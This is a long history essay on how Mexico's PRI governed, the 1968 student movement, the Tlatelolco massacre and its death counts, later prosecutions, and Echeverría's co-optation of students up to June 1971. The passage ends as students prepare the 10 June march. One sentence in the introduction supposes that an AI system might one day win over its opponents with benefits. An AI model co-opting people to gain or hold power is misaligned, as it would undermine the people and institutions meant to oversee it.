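# Repression and Co-optation in Mexico after the 1968 Student Movement

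## How did the PRI govern Mexico, and why did students challenge it in 1968?

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), under that name and two earlier ones, held the presidency of Mexico from 1929 to 2000. In the summer of 1968, students in Mexico City built a protest movement larger and bolder than any campus movement the party had faced before. On 2 October, ten days before the Olympic Games opened in the city, soldiers and security agents fired on a student rally in the Tlatelolco district and broke the movement. Luis Echeverría, the interior minister that year, became president in December 1970. His government freed most of the prisoners of 1968, enlarged the universities and gave public jobs to many members of the same generation. During the same years, the security forces tortured, killed and secretly abducted members of armed groups and their suspected supporters in what Mexicans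 call the dirty war.

It is hard to tell whether the jobs and money would have quieted anyone without the force, because the same government used both at the same time. The question also matters for any other power that tries to win over its opponents with benefits alone, which could one day include an AI system with no police or soldiers of its own.

### The party and the president

The party began as a way to stop the victors of the Mexican Revolution from fighting each other. In 1929 Plutarco Elías Calles, a former president, united regional bosses, generals, unions and peasant leagues in a loose confederation. Lázaro Cárdenas, president from 1934 to 1940, rebuilt it on mass organisations, chiefly the Confederation of Mexican Workers and the National Peasant Confederation. Within a year the party claimed 4.3 million members, according to the U.S. Library of Congress handbook Country Studies.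 In 1943 the party added a third bloc for state employees, shopkeepers, the urban poor and the middle classes. Mexicans called these blocs the party's "sectors", and most organised interests dealt with the government through one of them.

Membership in the ruling party's sectors brought benefits but limited members' choices. *Rethinking Democracy* (Davis and Brachet-Márquez, 1997) traces both to President Manuel Ávila Camacho (1940–46), who offered workers social security, minimum wages and public housing but ended each sector's freedom to put forward its own presidential candidate. His new labour code also required advance notice and state arbitration for a strike to be legal, so officials could outlaw strikes they disliked.

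The sectors were held together from day to day by *patronage*, in which a patron gives jobs, money or favours at his own discretion and expects loyalty or quiet in return. A family might get a public service in exchange for its vote, or a contractor might get a road to build. Cárdenas gave out such contracts after his presidency, when he headed a commission that awarded work on roads, canals and hospitals, as Wilton (2014) recounts in *Mexico 1968 Mechanisms of State Control*. The party dealt with people individually where it could, which made it harder for workers or peasants to unite against it. Inside the unions, leaders nicknamed *charros* were responsible for keeping members in line. Mexico's human rights commission, the CNDH (2026), defines *charrismo* as the subordination of a union to companies or the state at the expense of its members' pay and conditions. Where favours failed, the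 party could turn to electoral fraud, bribery and repression.

The president was also the party's real leader, but only for a single six-year term, the *sexenio*. The ban on re-election regularly opened up a great many offices, so ambitious people who had missed out could wait for the next round instead of rebelling.

The president chose his successor from his cabinet, a practice Mexicans called the *dedazo*, or tap of the finger. The party then announced the candidate, ratified him and ensured that he won. Calles had tried to keep ruling through the men he picked, until Cárdenas sent him into exile. After that, according to Americas Quarterly's *In Mexico, the Presidential “Dedazo” Is Weaker Than It Seems*, a president could name his successor as long as he gave up power himself.

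Accounts differ on how freely the president chose his successor. The political scientist Jorge Castañeda's *Perpetuating Power*, as reviewed in The American Prospect, treats the choice as private and personal, with unions and business counting for little. José López Portillo, president from 1976 to 1982, told Castañeda that a president was only the pointer on a scale and that labour was one of the heaviest weights on it. Former presidents have reasons to say this, since choosing alone would make them look like czars. Either way, ministers who wanted the presidency in 1968, including Echeverría, had to impress Gustavo Díaz Ordaz.

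### What happened to people who rebelled

When a group rebelled, officials usually talked first, then offered concessions, then used force. Their response to the railway strike of 1958–59 roughly followed this pattern.

In May 1958 a group of railway workers around Demetrio Vallejo calculated that inflation justified a raise of 350 pesos a month. The union's official leaders, who answered to the government, recommended 200, and the railway's manager asked for sixty days to study its finances. Vallejo's followers stopped work for two hours on 26 June, four hours the next day and six hours the day after. The president then decreed a raise of 215 pesos. The workers accepted the raise but still rejected their official leaders, and the government had to allow an open union election. Vallejo won it by 59,749 votes to 9, according to Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database. A second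 strike, in February 1959, lasted less than a day and won free medical care for workers' families and 30 million pesos for housing.

That contract left out several railway lines. On 25 March, in the holiday week before Easter, Vallejo called their workers out on strike. This time the labour board declared it illegal. Soldiers and police broke into strikers' homes, forced men to work at gunpoint and arrested several thousand. Time reported that a single army camp held more than 1,000 railwaymen. By 9 April the government had released enough of the arrested workers to run the trains and had put its own men back in charge of the union. Vallejo received a prison sentence of more than 16 years.

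The government had used force throughout. According to the chronology in INEHRM's *El movimiento estudiantil de 1968*, a short history from the state's institute for the study of the revolution, riot police broke up a railwaymen's rally on 28 June 1958, three days before the workers accepted the raise, and troops occupied the stations that August. The government treated striking doctors in the public hospitals similarly in 1964–65. Díaz Ordaz received them in person and later raised their pay, but in August 1965 police took over three hospitals, army doctors replaced the strikers, and the government dismissed hundreds and jailed the leaders.

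The softer part of this method, *co-optation*, means bringing actual or likely opponents into a regime by giving them benefits or positions so that they stop opposing it. Country Studies' *Reconciliation and Redistribution, 1970-76* describes the standard Mexican example, the government posts that thousands of intellectuals and young leftists received after 1970. *Selective repression* is violence or punishment that a regime uses against those who refuse its terms but not against those who accept them. When the railway strike ended, for example, the men whom the government needed on the trains went home, and the leader who had kept asking for more went to prison. The selection matters as much as the violence, because nobody would have had a reason to give in if those who did had gone to prison as well.

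### Why students did not fit

No sector of the PRI represented students as a group. Mexico's public universities were also autonomous, with a council of students, teachers and graduates running academic and administrative affairs without government interference. Students and much of the public regarded the campus as a sanctuary. In *Youth and the Echeverria Administration* (1971), the U.S. Embassy in Mexico noted that the campuses lay largely outside the control of party and government, and called students "one of the few free-floating elements in the Mexican political system". For that reason, it added, left-wing groups and rival PRI politicians all tried to use them. A politician who could control a student body, usually at some expense, could use it to embarrass a competitor. According to the embassy, most Mexicans believed that some contender for the presidency had encouraged the first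 disturbances of 1968, but it offered only guesses about who it was and no proof.

The government had informers and paid followers on campus, and at the National Polytechnic Institute it had the National Federation of Technical Students (FNET), whose leaders were used to bargaining with officials. It could also expect students to become easier to co-opt after they left university. In one of the cables that Doyle (2003) published in *Tlatelolco Massacre*, a collection of declassified U.S. records, the embassy observed that student leaders knew their careers would depend on the official party, which made them "more susceptible to official blandishments once they leave the student ranks". Three weeks after the shooting, a professor and PRI politician told an American diplomat over lunch that he expected most students to join "the system" within two years of leaving university.

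By the late 1960s many of them had grievances that the old arrangement did not address. Davis and Brachet-Márquez point to education policies that restricted entry to the universities, and to the party's suppression of a proposal by its own chief, Carlos Madrazo, to choose candidates in primary elections. *Re-envisioning Society* (Fox, 2012), which draws on the students' own leaflets and statements, adds the shrinking supply of jobs for graduates. The economy had grown by about 6 per cent a year between 1940 and 1960, but the gains went mostly to the top. According to figures Wilton cites, the richest fifth of families received 59.8 per cent of all family income in 1950 and 63.7 per cent in 1968, while the share of the poorest 60 per cent fell from 24.6 to 18.4 per cent.

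### From a street fight to a national strike

Those grievances help explain why the movement spread, but police violence started it. On 22 July 1968 pupils of two vocational schools attached to the Polytechnic fought with pupils of a private preparatory school, apparently with street gangs involved. The next day riot police, the *granaderos*, chased pupils into Vocational School 5 and beat them. Revista de la Universidad de México's *Relación de los hechos* (1968), a day-by-day chronicle that staff of the National Autonomous University (UNAM) compiled that autumn, quotes a newspaper account in which the police taunted the pupils and lay in wait for them after the fight was over.

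The FNET got a permit and marched in protest on 26 July. Part of the crowd continued towards the Zócalo, the city's main square, joined a left-wing rally for the anniversary of the Cuban revolution, and clashed with the police. Three days of barricades and burning buses followed. Early on 30 July the army moved in, and paratroopers fired a bazooka at the door of a preparatory school. At half past three that morning Echeverría told reporters that the government had acted to protect university autonomy. In *Los primeros días*, a study of the ten days after 23 July, Rodríguez Kuri (2003) puts much of the blame for the protest's spread on the police, who did not know how to handle a riot.

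The government then turned to the usual bargaining. Later that day the mayor, Alfonso Corona del Rosal, met with the FNET's leaders for more than two hours. He promised to pull the riot police out of Vocational School 5 within an hour and the army within two, and to free their arrested comrades. If there were new disturbances, he said, "we shall be very sorry, and we shall impose order again". The warning was meant to make the students remember the soldiers even after the army left. It illustrates a *reserve of violence*, force that a regime is believed able and willing to use, whether or not it is using it.

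But he was bargaining with the wrong people. Two days earlier students at the Polytechnic had discussed a strike whose demands included the abolition of the FNET and the expulsion of PRI members from the student body. On 2 August the striking schools formed the National Strike Council (CNH), with delegates from UNAM, the Polytechnic, teacher-training colleges and even private universities. Fox calls the alliance unexpected, since UNAM trained the elite and the Polytechnic drew on the middle and working classes. The CNH's petition, according to the educational site Red Escolar, displaced the FNET's. It had six points:

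- freedom for political prisoners;
- dismissal of the police generals Luis Cueto and Raúl Mendiolea;
- abolition of the *granaderos*;
- repeal of articles 145 and 145 bis of the penal code, on "social dissolution";
- compensation for the families of the dead and for the injured;
- an inquiry into which officials were responsible for the repression.

All six demands concerned the state's means of punishing dissent, rather than fees, examinations or jobs. Article 145 made it a crime to spread a foreign government's political ideas in ways that disturbed the peace, and the authorities had used it against railway workers, teachers and doctors. Vallejo was still in prison and on hunger strike the week the trouble began. Granting the petition would have meant giving up much of the force that backed every government offer. State Department analysts thought some of the demands were far from excessive,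 and attributed the government's refusal to its unwillingness to let any part of society challenge its authority.

### August and September

For most of August the government held back. A committee under Echeverría had decided to let the students "effervesce" while troops stayed on alert. *Mexican Student Riots Highly Embarrassing But Not a Threat to Stability* (Hughes, 1968), a note by the State Department's intelligence chief, reported that officials were working quietly with student leaders and with UNAM's rector, Javier Barros Sierra, and had advised him to allow protest on campus and even to criticise the government. The note may overstate how far the rector was following anyone's advice, because American reporting, as Doyle points out, relied heavily on Echeverría and on the head of the Federal Security Directorate (DFS), the political police under the interior ministry, Gobernación.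 On 1 August Barros Sierra led a march of about 80,000 people, and on the same day Díaz Ordaz offered his "outstretched hand" to whoever would take it.

Officials expected the students to get bored or quarrel, and agents worked to divide them, but the marches grew. The CIA's *Mexican Student Disorders* (1968) put the crowd at about 150,000 on 13 August and 200,000 on 27 August. Other estimates for the second march, the largest, range from about 100,000 (the embassy) to a little over 500,000 (CNDH, 2025). The students wanted a public dialogue and turned down the mayor's offer of a three-sided commission. Officials could buy off or frighten a leader in private talks, but they had fewer chances to do so when a council of delegates debated in the open.

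On 27 August the crowd in the Zócalo insulted the president by name, which Mexicans did not do, and raised a red and black flag in place of the national one. The State Department's analysts concluded that Díaz Ordaz had lost patience. The embassy saw a further reason for the change, writing that if he tolerated the protests much longer, the public might decide that he lacked the "means or courage to deal with students". The government seems to have felt that its threats would soon stop frightening people if it never carried them out.

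Díaz Ordaz still mixed offers with warnings in his annual address on 1 September. He proposed congressional hearings on Article 145 and said he would free any political prisoner whose case someone brought to him, though he denied knowing of any. He also promised to use force if he had to. The CNH rejected the offers and held a silent march on 13 September, which the CIA estimated at 75,000 to 100,000 people. Few workers or peasants had joined the students. Both groups were inside the party and, according to the CIA, "closely controlled". American analysts agreed that students alone could not bring the government down.

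The government wanted the streets quiet before the Olympic Games opened on 12 October. On 18 September the army occupied UNAM's main campus on the president's order, while Gobernación directed the press coverage, according to the CNDH (2025). Barros Sierra called the occupation an excessive act of force and offered his resignation, which the university's governing board refused. The CIA counted a dozen or more students killed in fighting around the Polytechnic's schools over the following days. By 26 September five of the CNH's ten leaders were under arrest and the others were in hiding. The next day the embassy reported that the government no longer sought a compromise and meant to end all organised student action before the Games. The strikers still free called a meeting for 2 October in the Plaza of the Three Cultures at Tlatelolco, and the embassy noted that the government had not said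 whether it would allow the meeting.

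## What happened at Tlatelolco, and what did it do to the movement?

On the morning of 2 October, three members of the CNH, Luis González de Alba, Gilberto Guevara Niebla and Anselmo Muñoz, met the president's representatives, Andrés Caso and Jorge de la Vega Domínguez. The two officials had been meeting CNH delegates since 28 September, and the army had left UNAM's campus on the 30th. According to INEHRM, all three student negotiators were under arrest by the night of 2 October.

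### The rally and the shooting

The Plaza of the Three Cultures is a square inside a large housing estate. The CNH's speakers addressed the crowd from the Chihuahua building, an apartment block beside the square. According to INEHRM, the rally began at half past three and drew more than 15,000 people, including railwaymen, electricians, shopkeepers and reporters. *LITEMPO* (Morley, 2006), a study of the CIA's informants inside the Mexican government, puts the start at about five o'clock and the crowd at 5,000 to 10,000. Tanks stood around the square and soldiers sat on them cleaning their bayonets, but in Morley's account the mood was not particularly tense.

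The forces around the plaza had different orders. According to Morley, army commanders had just received instructions to stop the meeting, isolate and detain its leaders, and hand them over to the DFS. The Olympia Battalion, officers in civilian clothes with a white glove on the left hand, waited in the doorways of the Chihuahua building. When they saw a flare, they were to let nobody enter or leave the plaza until the leaders were in custody. Police officers also had orders to arrest the CNH.

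General Luis Gutiérrez Oropeza had posted ten armed men on an upper floor of the Chihuahua building with orders to shoot into the crowd, although the rest of the plan looks like one for a mass arrest. Almost nobody knew about the armed men until the magazine Proceso published an account in 1999.

The students had planned to march from the plaza to the Polytechnic's Santo Tomás campus, which the army still occupied. A speaker had just told the crowd that the march was off because of the threat of army violence. Then, at ten past six according to INEHRM, a helicopter dropped a flare. Soldiers advanced, paramilitaries in the surrounding buildings fired on them, and the soldiers fired too. People ran to the far end of the square, met a line of soldiers coming the other way, and ran back into the gunfire.

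The shooting went on until about one in the morning. Some 5,000 soldiers took part, searching and occupying several apartment blocks. Informants told American military intelligence that soldiers had fired wildly at the buildings and looted the shops on the ground floors. The Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci was wounded and refused to make a statement in hospital until she could reach her embassy. By the early hours of 3 October, the DFS was reporting more than a thousand people detained. Many of the CNH's leaders were by then at Military Camp No. 1, an army base in the capital.

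### The story of the student snipers

The government blamed extremists and Communist agitators, and claimed that student snipers had ambushed the army. On 3 October the Senate declared the use of force fully justified. American officials at first believed the sniper story. The embassy reported the next morning that the snipers had used prepared positions, which it thought "should be obvious even to opponents of government". The CIA station in Mexico City reported that students had fired first and that most of those on the speakers' platform had guns.

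By 20 October the embassy was reporting only that versions differed on who fired first and from where. Its political counsellor, Wallace Stuart, noted that the CIA had offered some fifteen versions, several of them flatly contradictory, all from "generally reliable sources" or "trained observers".

Morley's research explains much of the confusion. Winston Scott, the CIA's station chief, ran a network of twelve informants at the top of the Mexican government, including Díaz Ordaz, Echeverría and Fernando Gutiérrez Barrios, the head of the DFS. Scott passed on what they told him as intelligence. When the White House asked him to confirm Díaz Ordaz's claim that the guns were new and had their serial numbers filed off, he could not, and he had no conclusive evidence of foreign involvement either. The early American reports therefore add very little to the Mexican government's own account.

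The FBI had a more elaborate version, in which an armed Trotskyist group called the Olympia Brigade fired first. The CIA thought that a student group with that name existed and meant to disrupt the Games. But the plain-clothes unit in the Chihuahua building had nearly the same name, and on 22 October American military intelligence reported that the Mexican army was training a 1,500-man unit called "Brigada Olympia". The FBI's sources may have confused the two. A second FBI report, which Doyle knew only through a State Department telegram, attributed the shooting to confusion between the army and security agents.

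Better evidence came only when Mexico opened its archives. When Doyle published thirty American documents in 1998, Mexico was still withholding its army and police files on grounds of national security. Vicente Fox, the president who ended the PRI's long rule in 2000, had millions of military, police and intelligence records released in 2002. In one of them, a letter to the attorney general dated 17 October 1968, the head of the capital's forensic service described the paths of the bullets that hit 26 of the dead. Most had struck horizontally. Doyle (2006), in *The Dead of Tlatelolco*, takes this to mean that they came from soldiers' guns in the plaza and not from snipers in the apartments above.

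The wound angles count against both student snipers and Gutiérrez Oropeza's ten gunmen as the main killers, although they are imperfect evidence because victims may have been running or crouching when they were shot. Troops on the ground probably did most of the killing, whoever opened fire from upstairs. This is hard to reconcile with reports American military intelligence received at the time that soldiers had not fired indiscriminately into the crowd.

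### How many people died

The counts differ mostly because people made them in different ways.

| Deaths | Who counted, and how | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 7, then 20 | The president's spokesman, within hours | A guess |
| 26 | The DFS, from hospitals and police stations, early on 3 October | Too early for people who died of their wounds later |
| 27 | CNH members, in a legal complaint of November 1971 | Offered as a list of only "some of the victims" |
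| 32 | A special prosecutor, from police, army and intelligence files, 2006 | Includes people who died before 2 October |
| 44 | Doyle, from declassified Mexican files, 2006 | Leaves out anyone whom officials did not record, or whose file is still closed |
| 190 | The CNH, three days after the shooting (150 civilians, 40 soldiers) | Made while many of its leaders were in custody |
| Up to 200 | An FBI source, early October 1968 | Unnamed source, no stated method |
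| 325 | John Rodda, a Guardian sports writer, from what he saw and from interviews | Different witnesses may have counted the same bodies |

Doyle works at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that gets government files declassified and publishes them. Her team searched the Mexican records for eight months and counted a death only if it appeared in more than one of them. They could name 34 of the 44 dead. The other ten were unidentified bodies that the attorney general's office had described in its autopsies. The dead included students, soldiers, workers, a teacher, a housewife and a fifteen-year-old maid.

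This number is a minimum because it covers only people who were recorded at a hospital, a police station or the morgue. Witnesses also described soldiers' trucks arriving after the shooting and men throwing bodies into them. The army's records would show whether that happened, but the defence ministry gave the archive nothing relevant to the massacre. Doyle's team knew of army reports on the deaths of two soldiers only because Proceso had printed them in a book in 1980. Archivists also withheld some documents one week and released them the next. *Revisiting 1968*, an essay from the Latin American Studies Association, describes the Mexican files more generally as the product of many deletions and rewritings.

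There is also some evidence that bodies could disappear. On 2 August, two months before Tlatelolco, the CIA reported that troops had taken a dead student away in an ambulance and that the family could not find out where the body was. But a CIA source dismissed a rumour that the military hospital was cremating students, because the hospital had no crematorium.

The case for several hundred dead depends almost entirely on eyewitness accounts from that night. Many witnesses independently spoke of hundreds of bodies, and their accounts deserve serious consideration, but the square was dark, and wounded and terrified people were also lying on the ground. If hundreds died, one would expect hundreds of families to have come forward in the decades since. The CNH's own complaint, submitted with testimony from 63 witnesses, named 27 dead. Families did have reasons to keep quiet in 1968. When the body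 of Carlos Beltrán, an engineering student, arrived home in Sinaloa, an agent reported that his father wanted to keep it out of the hands of students.

Doyle admits that she used the figure of 300 herself, and now thinks it means nothing without documents. The historian Sergio Aguayo called it "terrible to have arrived at a number of those killed by consensus". At least 44 people died, and the real total may well be higher, but nobody has produced evidence of hundreds of deaths. An AFP report in The Standard, *Mexico's new president offers apology for 1968 student massacre* (2024), still gave an official figure of 30 deaths and an estimate of about 400 from relatives and activists.

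Students deciding in October 1968 whether to march again had none of these records. The government admitted to very few deaths, while their friends talked of hundreds.

### How the strike ended

The movement survived the massacre at first. The CNH blamed the government and kept up the strike. On 4 October the CIA described an "ugly mood" among the students, with many talking of reprisals, and doctors in the capital decided to strike in protest. Octavio Paz, Mexico's best-known poet and its ambassador to India, gave up his post. But the CNH had lost many of its best-known leaders, and those still free had to decide whom they could trust.

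The worst blow to that trust came from Sócrates Campos Lemus, a CNH leader whom the army was holding at Military Camp No. 1. On 5 October he said that armed columns of students had been at Tlatelolco, and that politicians and intellectuals were involved in the movement. He accused Carlos Madrazo, the former party chief who had wanted primary elections, among others, of funding it. State Department analysts concluded within days that the government had "arranged" the accusation, perhaps to shift the blame to people it could easily destroy. According to the CIA, many students had long suspected Campos Lemus of being a government agent.

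Doyle's documents do not settle whether Campos Lemus was an agent. A prisoner in an army camp might talk without being one, and the CIA was only passing on a suspicion. It made little difference to the movement, because either the police had had an agent in its council or others in custody might be made to talk as he had. The government also got a confession that let it blame its own violence on a plot by its critics.

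Meanwhile the government went on negotiating. On 8 October Caso and De la Vega announced that they had met five more CNH members several times. The CNH replied that these were informal conversations and that it could not settle anything without the student assemblies. The Games opened in complete order. The government had given thousands of free tickets for the ceremony to its supporters, so that the crowd would applaud the president and fewer seats would be left for students. The CIA reported that many intellectuals were looking for work abroad and expected a crackdown once the visitors had gone home.

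By 25 October the CNH was asking for much less. It wanted the release of the detained students, the withdrawal of troops from Santo Tomás and an end to the repression before any public dialogue on its six points. The CIA described the government's approach that week as "moderate conciliatory tactics", and added that two army units of 1,500 men each were in training in case those tactics failed.

A threat to their education finally brought the students back. The president's representatives hinted to the CNH that the government meant to close UNAM, the Polytechnic and the national teachers' college. The CIA also reported threats of closure in the second half of November. UNAM's own council urged the students to consider the danger to the university's existence. On 21 November, nine days after promising to fight on until the government met all its demands, the CNH voted unanimously to return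 to class.

It is hard to say how much the shooting influenced this vote. Many students had stayed out for four months and stood to lose a year, so some might have gone back anyway. But a threat to close the universities must have been easier to believe from a government that had sent the army into them in September and opened fire in October.

On 4 December, the CNH formally called off the strike after 130 days without winning its six demands. It did so before a little over 5,000 people at the Polytechnic's Zacatenco campus; in August it had drawn crowds many times larger. It dissolved itself two days later. But a DFS agent reported on 10 December that assemblies at four vocational schools had decided to continue the strike, and that pupils at one of them had asked to name its auditorium after Guillermo Rivera Torres, a schoolmate who had died in the plaza.

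Those who remained in custody went to Lecumberri, the capital's old prison and now the home of the national archive. Some were held there until Echeverría was president. Outside, students directed some of their anger at their own associations. At a ceremony at the teachers' college on the second anniversary of the massacre, students called the army and police murderers of the people and stood in silence for a dead classmate, Juan Rojas Luna. Other students, from the Polytechnic and elsewhere, then interrupted to protest the student associations' feeble response to the massacre. In May 1969, American military intelligence had judged new disorders unlikely because the students felt that the public had turned against them.

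### Who gave the orders

In his annual address of September 1969, Díaz Ordaz took full responsibility for his government's actions. The address makes clear that he was politically responsible, but not who gave which orders.

The 1999 account in Proceso traces the ten gunmen to Díaz Ordaz through General Gutiérrez Oropeza. Morley calls Gutiérrez Oropeza the chief of staff of the Mexican military, but Literal Magazine's *'68* describes him as head of the Presidential General Staff, the president's own military office. If *'68* is right, he could have received his orders directly from Díaz Ordaz rather than through the defence minister.

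An American military intelligence report of March 1969 fits this picture. It describes the defence minister as angry with Gutiérrez Oropeza and another general, Mario Ballesteros Prieto, because they had ignored his order to keep troops out of Tlatelolco. According to the report, the soldiers were only supposed to surround the students, watch them and confine the demonstration to that part of the city. The report is important because it describes a quarrel over the operation thirty years before Proceso published its story. But it relies on a single unnamed source, and its account clears the minister. It also conflicts with the orders to stop the meeting that Morley describes. Someone in the presidency may have wanted a provocation that would justify the arrests, or planners may have placed several armed groups around the crowd without thinking it through or telling the groups about each other.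 The gunmen's reported orders suggest a deliberate provocation, but it is difficult to be confident without the army's files.

Echeverría's part is harder to document. Since July he had headed the committee that managed the government's response, and the DFS, which was to receive the captured leaders, belonged to his ministry. The CIA concluded in January 1971 that he "shares heavily in the blame", and the embassy later called him "undoubtedly a key decision-maker" in 1968. Both are informed judgements by people who knew him, but neither identifies an order he gave.

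Luis Echeverría attributed his rise to his conduct in 1968, but his accounts of that conduct contradict each other. National Security Archive (2022) published the record of a 1974 meeting at which he told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that he had risen because he "joined with Díaz Ordaz and maintained order" against communist and student outbreaks. In 1998 he told a reporter from El Universal that the president had handled everything, and that 1968 had helped his career because he himself had not intervened at all. By May 1969 American military intelligence was already reporting that the PRI had chosen him as its next presidential candidate.

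### The prosecution and the apologies

For thirty years no official inquiry got far. An independent truth commission in 1993 lacked the time, money and authority to reach a conclusion, and a special committee in 1998 ran out of evidence. In November 2001 Fox announced a special prosecutor for the crimes of that period and gave the post to Ignacio Carrillo Prieto. In 2004 Carrillo charged Echeverría with genocide over Tlatelolco and the attack on a student march in June 1971.

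Genocide was a difficult charge to prove for a government's attack on its political opponents. The embassy, which called the effort controversial, thought Carrillo was treating the 1971 killings as a concerted attempt by the state to eliminate a specific group. The historical work also went badly. Carrillo's researchers finished a draft report in December 2005, which became public only because someone leaked it. Doyle found it full of errors, including the attribution of the attorney general's own report on Tlatelolco to the CNH. The final version of November 2006 repeated that mistake.

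A court put Echeverría under house arrest in 2006, but the courts cleared him in 2009. He died in July 2022, aged 100, without a conviction.

Official acknowledgement came after it was too late to punish him. Mexico's human rights commission (CNDH) issued a formal recommendation on the case in 2023, and its *Crimen de lesa humanidad* (2025) calls the massacre a crime against humanity. Claudia Sheinbaum, who calls herself a "daughter of '68", issued a decree with the same finding on 2 October 2024, the day after she took office as president. According to SCJN's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2024), the Supreme Court's digest of the official gazette, the state "politically" recognises that the government's violence at Tlatelolco was a crime against humanity. This recognition carries moral weight but is not a criminal conviction.

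The interior minister, Rosa Icela Rodríguez, who now held Echeverría's old post, delivered the public apology. Pablo Gómez, a former political prisoner from the movement, was among the witnesses, according to La Jornada's *Sheinbaum dedica primera mañanera a conmemorar el 2 de octubre* (2024). The president's legal adviser, Ernestina Godoy, said in Norte Digital's *Estado mexicano ofrece disculpa pública por matanza de estudiantes de Tlatelolco* that the Mexican state had never before made an express and formal political acknowledgement of its responsibility. The decree commits the government to preventing any repetition.

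Many who had been asking for justice wanted more. BI Noticias' *2 de octubre* reported that the decree names Díaz Ordaz as the only person responsible, leaving out Echeverría and the generals. At the march that afternoon, people complained that an apology was not enough and objected to the official account of the army's role in the killing.

On the anniversary in 2026, Sheinbaum again acknowledged that the state and Díaz Ordaz were responsible and promised that the state would never again repress a social movement, according to Sociedad Noticias' *Sheinbaum recuerda Tlatelolco y afirma* (2026). On the same day, former student leaders condemned the legal manoeuvres that had kept Echeverría from punishment, Nájera reported in *A 58 años de la masacre de Tlatelolco, exigen justicia plena* (2026).

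## Why was a student march attacked in June 1971 while Echeverría was courting students?

When Echeverría became president on 1 December 1970, many students blamed him for Tlatelolco. That month he told Galo Plaza, the head of the Organization of American States, that Mexico's revolutionary past no longer inspired the young and that he would have to give the government a new direction to keep their support. The policy that followed, which he called the *democratic opening* (*apertura democrática*), consisted of dialogue with critics, freer public criticism and the recruitment of young people into government. In June 1971, a paramilitary group on the payroll of the Mexico City government attacked the first large student march in the capital since 1968 and killed dozens of people.

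### Dialogues, releases and a settlement

On 28 May 1971 the U.S. Embassy in Mexico sent Washington an assessment of Echeverría's first six months in office. He was travelling constantly and made a point of meeting student groups wherever he went. As far as the embassy could tell, nobody screened the questions. He rejected some of the students' proposals but often agreed that there was much in Mexico they should criticise. The embassy called this "an old technique for moderating opposition" and thought it probably worked on all but the most hardened. He had also appointed many young officials, and the PRI now required people under 26 on every preliminary list of candidates for municipal office.

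Echeverría offered students less on policy. He rejected a call from the PRI's own youth leader to nationalise the banks, and the December tax increases were small. The embassy judged that he could not meet the economic demands of politically active students, who stood well to the left of the country's leaders. It thought he might at most convince the less radical students that he was moving Mexico in their direction.

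The prisoners of 1968 were a more urgent problem. More than 200 men were held in Lecumberri, and four women in another Mexico City prison. A judge was still sentencing prisoners in November 1970, weeks before Echeverría took office. Echeverría began releasing them in December, and most were out by late May 1971.

The best-known leaders had to leave the country. Allier Montaño, Musotti and Mejía Arregui (2024), in *Violencia de Estado en México*, reconstruct their departure from interviews, newspapers and diplomatic files. In March 1971, the prisoners were offered freedom in return for exile. An official from Gobernación then brought a typewriter to Lecumberri and made out their passports. Six leaders flew to Lima on 27 April. Six more landed in Montevideo, where the Uruguayan authorities held them for eight days before deporting them to Chile. Between 16 and 22 people left under these terms,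 depending on the count.

The offer divided the prisoners. Communist Party members voted to stay in prison, and their group split when some left anyway. The novelist José Revueltas, a fellow prisoner, complained that the exiles had chosen themselves, had paid their own fares because their families could afford it, and had left the others exposed. Gilberto Guevara Niebla answered that the government had given them a choice between exile and endless prison. He and Raúl Álvarez Garín, another CNH leader, also accepted because the men leaving faced the heaviest charges, including homicide, and once they were free the government could hardly justify holding the rest. Heberto Castillo, an older engineer who had supported the movement, at first refused to sign for his provisional release. "They put me in by force and they are taking me out by force," he said, according to his widow.

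The tactic seems to have worked, since Echeverría freed all the prisoners before his term ended. But the government also gained, because it never had to admit that it had jailed anyone for political reasons. Mexico's ambassador to Uruguay wrote to a Montevideo newspaper that his country had no political prisoners and that the six men were common offenders who had decided to travel. An unconditional amnesty for the offences of 1968 came only in May 1976.

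The exile lasted little more than a month. The prisoners' mothers pressed Mario Moya Palencia, the interior minister, to say when their sons could return. Eight of the exiles landed in Mexico City on 3 June, and more than a thousand young people met them at the airport with flowers and placards. The next day Moya Palencia told reporters that the men had gone abroad by choice, to study, and could come back whenever they liked.

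At about the same time, Echeverría was settling a dispute over the state university in Monterrey. The congress of Nuevo León had passed a law reducing the university's autonomy. Protesters shut the university down on 1 May, and the governor, Eduardo Elizondo, sent in police. Echeverría had the law annulled and the university's autonomy restored, and both the governor and the rector resigned. The American consul reported that conservatives in Monterrey were shocked by the sudden reversal of their apparent victory (Doyle 2003, *The Corpus Christi Massacre*).

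### Money for some students, beatings for others

In its May assessment, the U.S. Embassy in Mexico also said the government was covertly using "both a carrot and a stick". The government had reportedly offered money to any student group that rejected Marxism and supported the administration's programmes. The stick was the Francisco Villa Group, a band of toughs that the Mexico City government organised and paid to frighten left-wing leaders and break up meetings. The embassy reported that a number of students had died in the past year and many more had been hurt.

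According to the embassy, the government wanted to break the *struggle committees*, the school-based groups that had carried on the movement after the CNH dissolved itself and dominated student affairs at UNAM. It also wanted to prevent any other united student organisation from forming, because it feared a body that could bargain for all students, as the CNH had done, and preferred many small groups that depended on it for money.

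None of this was new. Mexicans call hired campus toughs *porros* and their gangs *porras*, after the cheering squads at university sports. The fullest account of how they worked is *El diez de junio de 1971 y la disidencia estudiantil*, a chapter of the special prosecutor's draft report, which quotes police and army files at length. In February 1969 the FNET, the Polytechnic student federation that the strikers had wanted to abolish, wrote to Díaz Ordaz to complain that its subsidy had stopped the previous July. It said it was working to replace the struggle committees, which was hard without money. In June 1970 newspapers printed a photograph of Polytechnic porros at a breakfast for Echeverría, then the PRI's presidential candidate.

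Some porros benefited from the violence. In 1971 one known as El Mame told a reporter that the captain of his gang, who had never gone to class either, had passed with honours and was now studying law. The captain, he said, "did know how to profit from the fights". Beating people up could therefore lead to the same careers that the government offered well-behaved students. In March 1969 porros shot six pupils of a UNAM preparatory school while trying to rob them, killing one. According to *El diez de junio*, the police in such cases arrested students and left the gangs alone.

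### The afternoon of 10 June

Students in the capital had called a march for Corpus Christi, Thursday 10 June, in support of the Monterrey university. After the settlement, their assemblies debated whether to go ahead and whether the state would let them march or attack them. The assembly at the Jesuit-run Universidad Iberoamericana at first voted against marching. The committee coordinating the struggle committees did not trust the settlement and regarded the Nuevo León law as a trial run for government intervention in every university. The marchers also demanded the release of the remaining political prisoners, independent trade unions and the withdrawal of Echeverría's education reform, among other things. Above all, they wanted to protest in the streets again, which they had hardly done since 1968.

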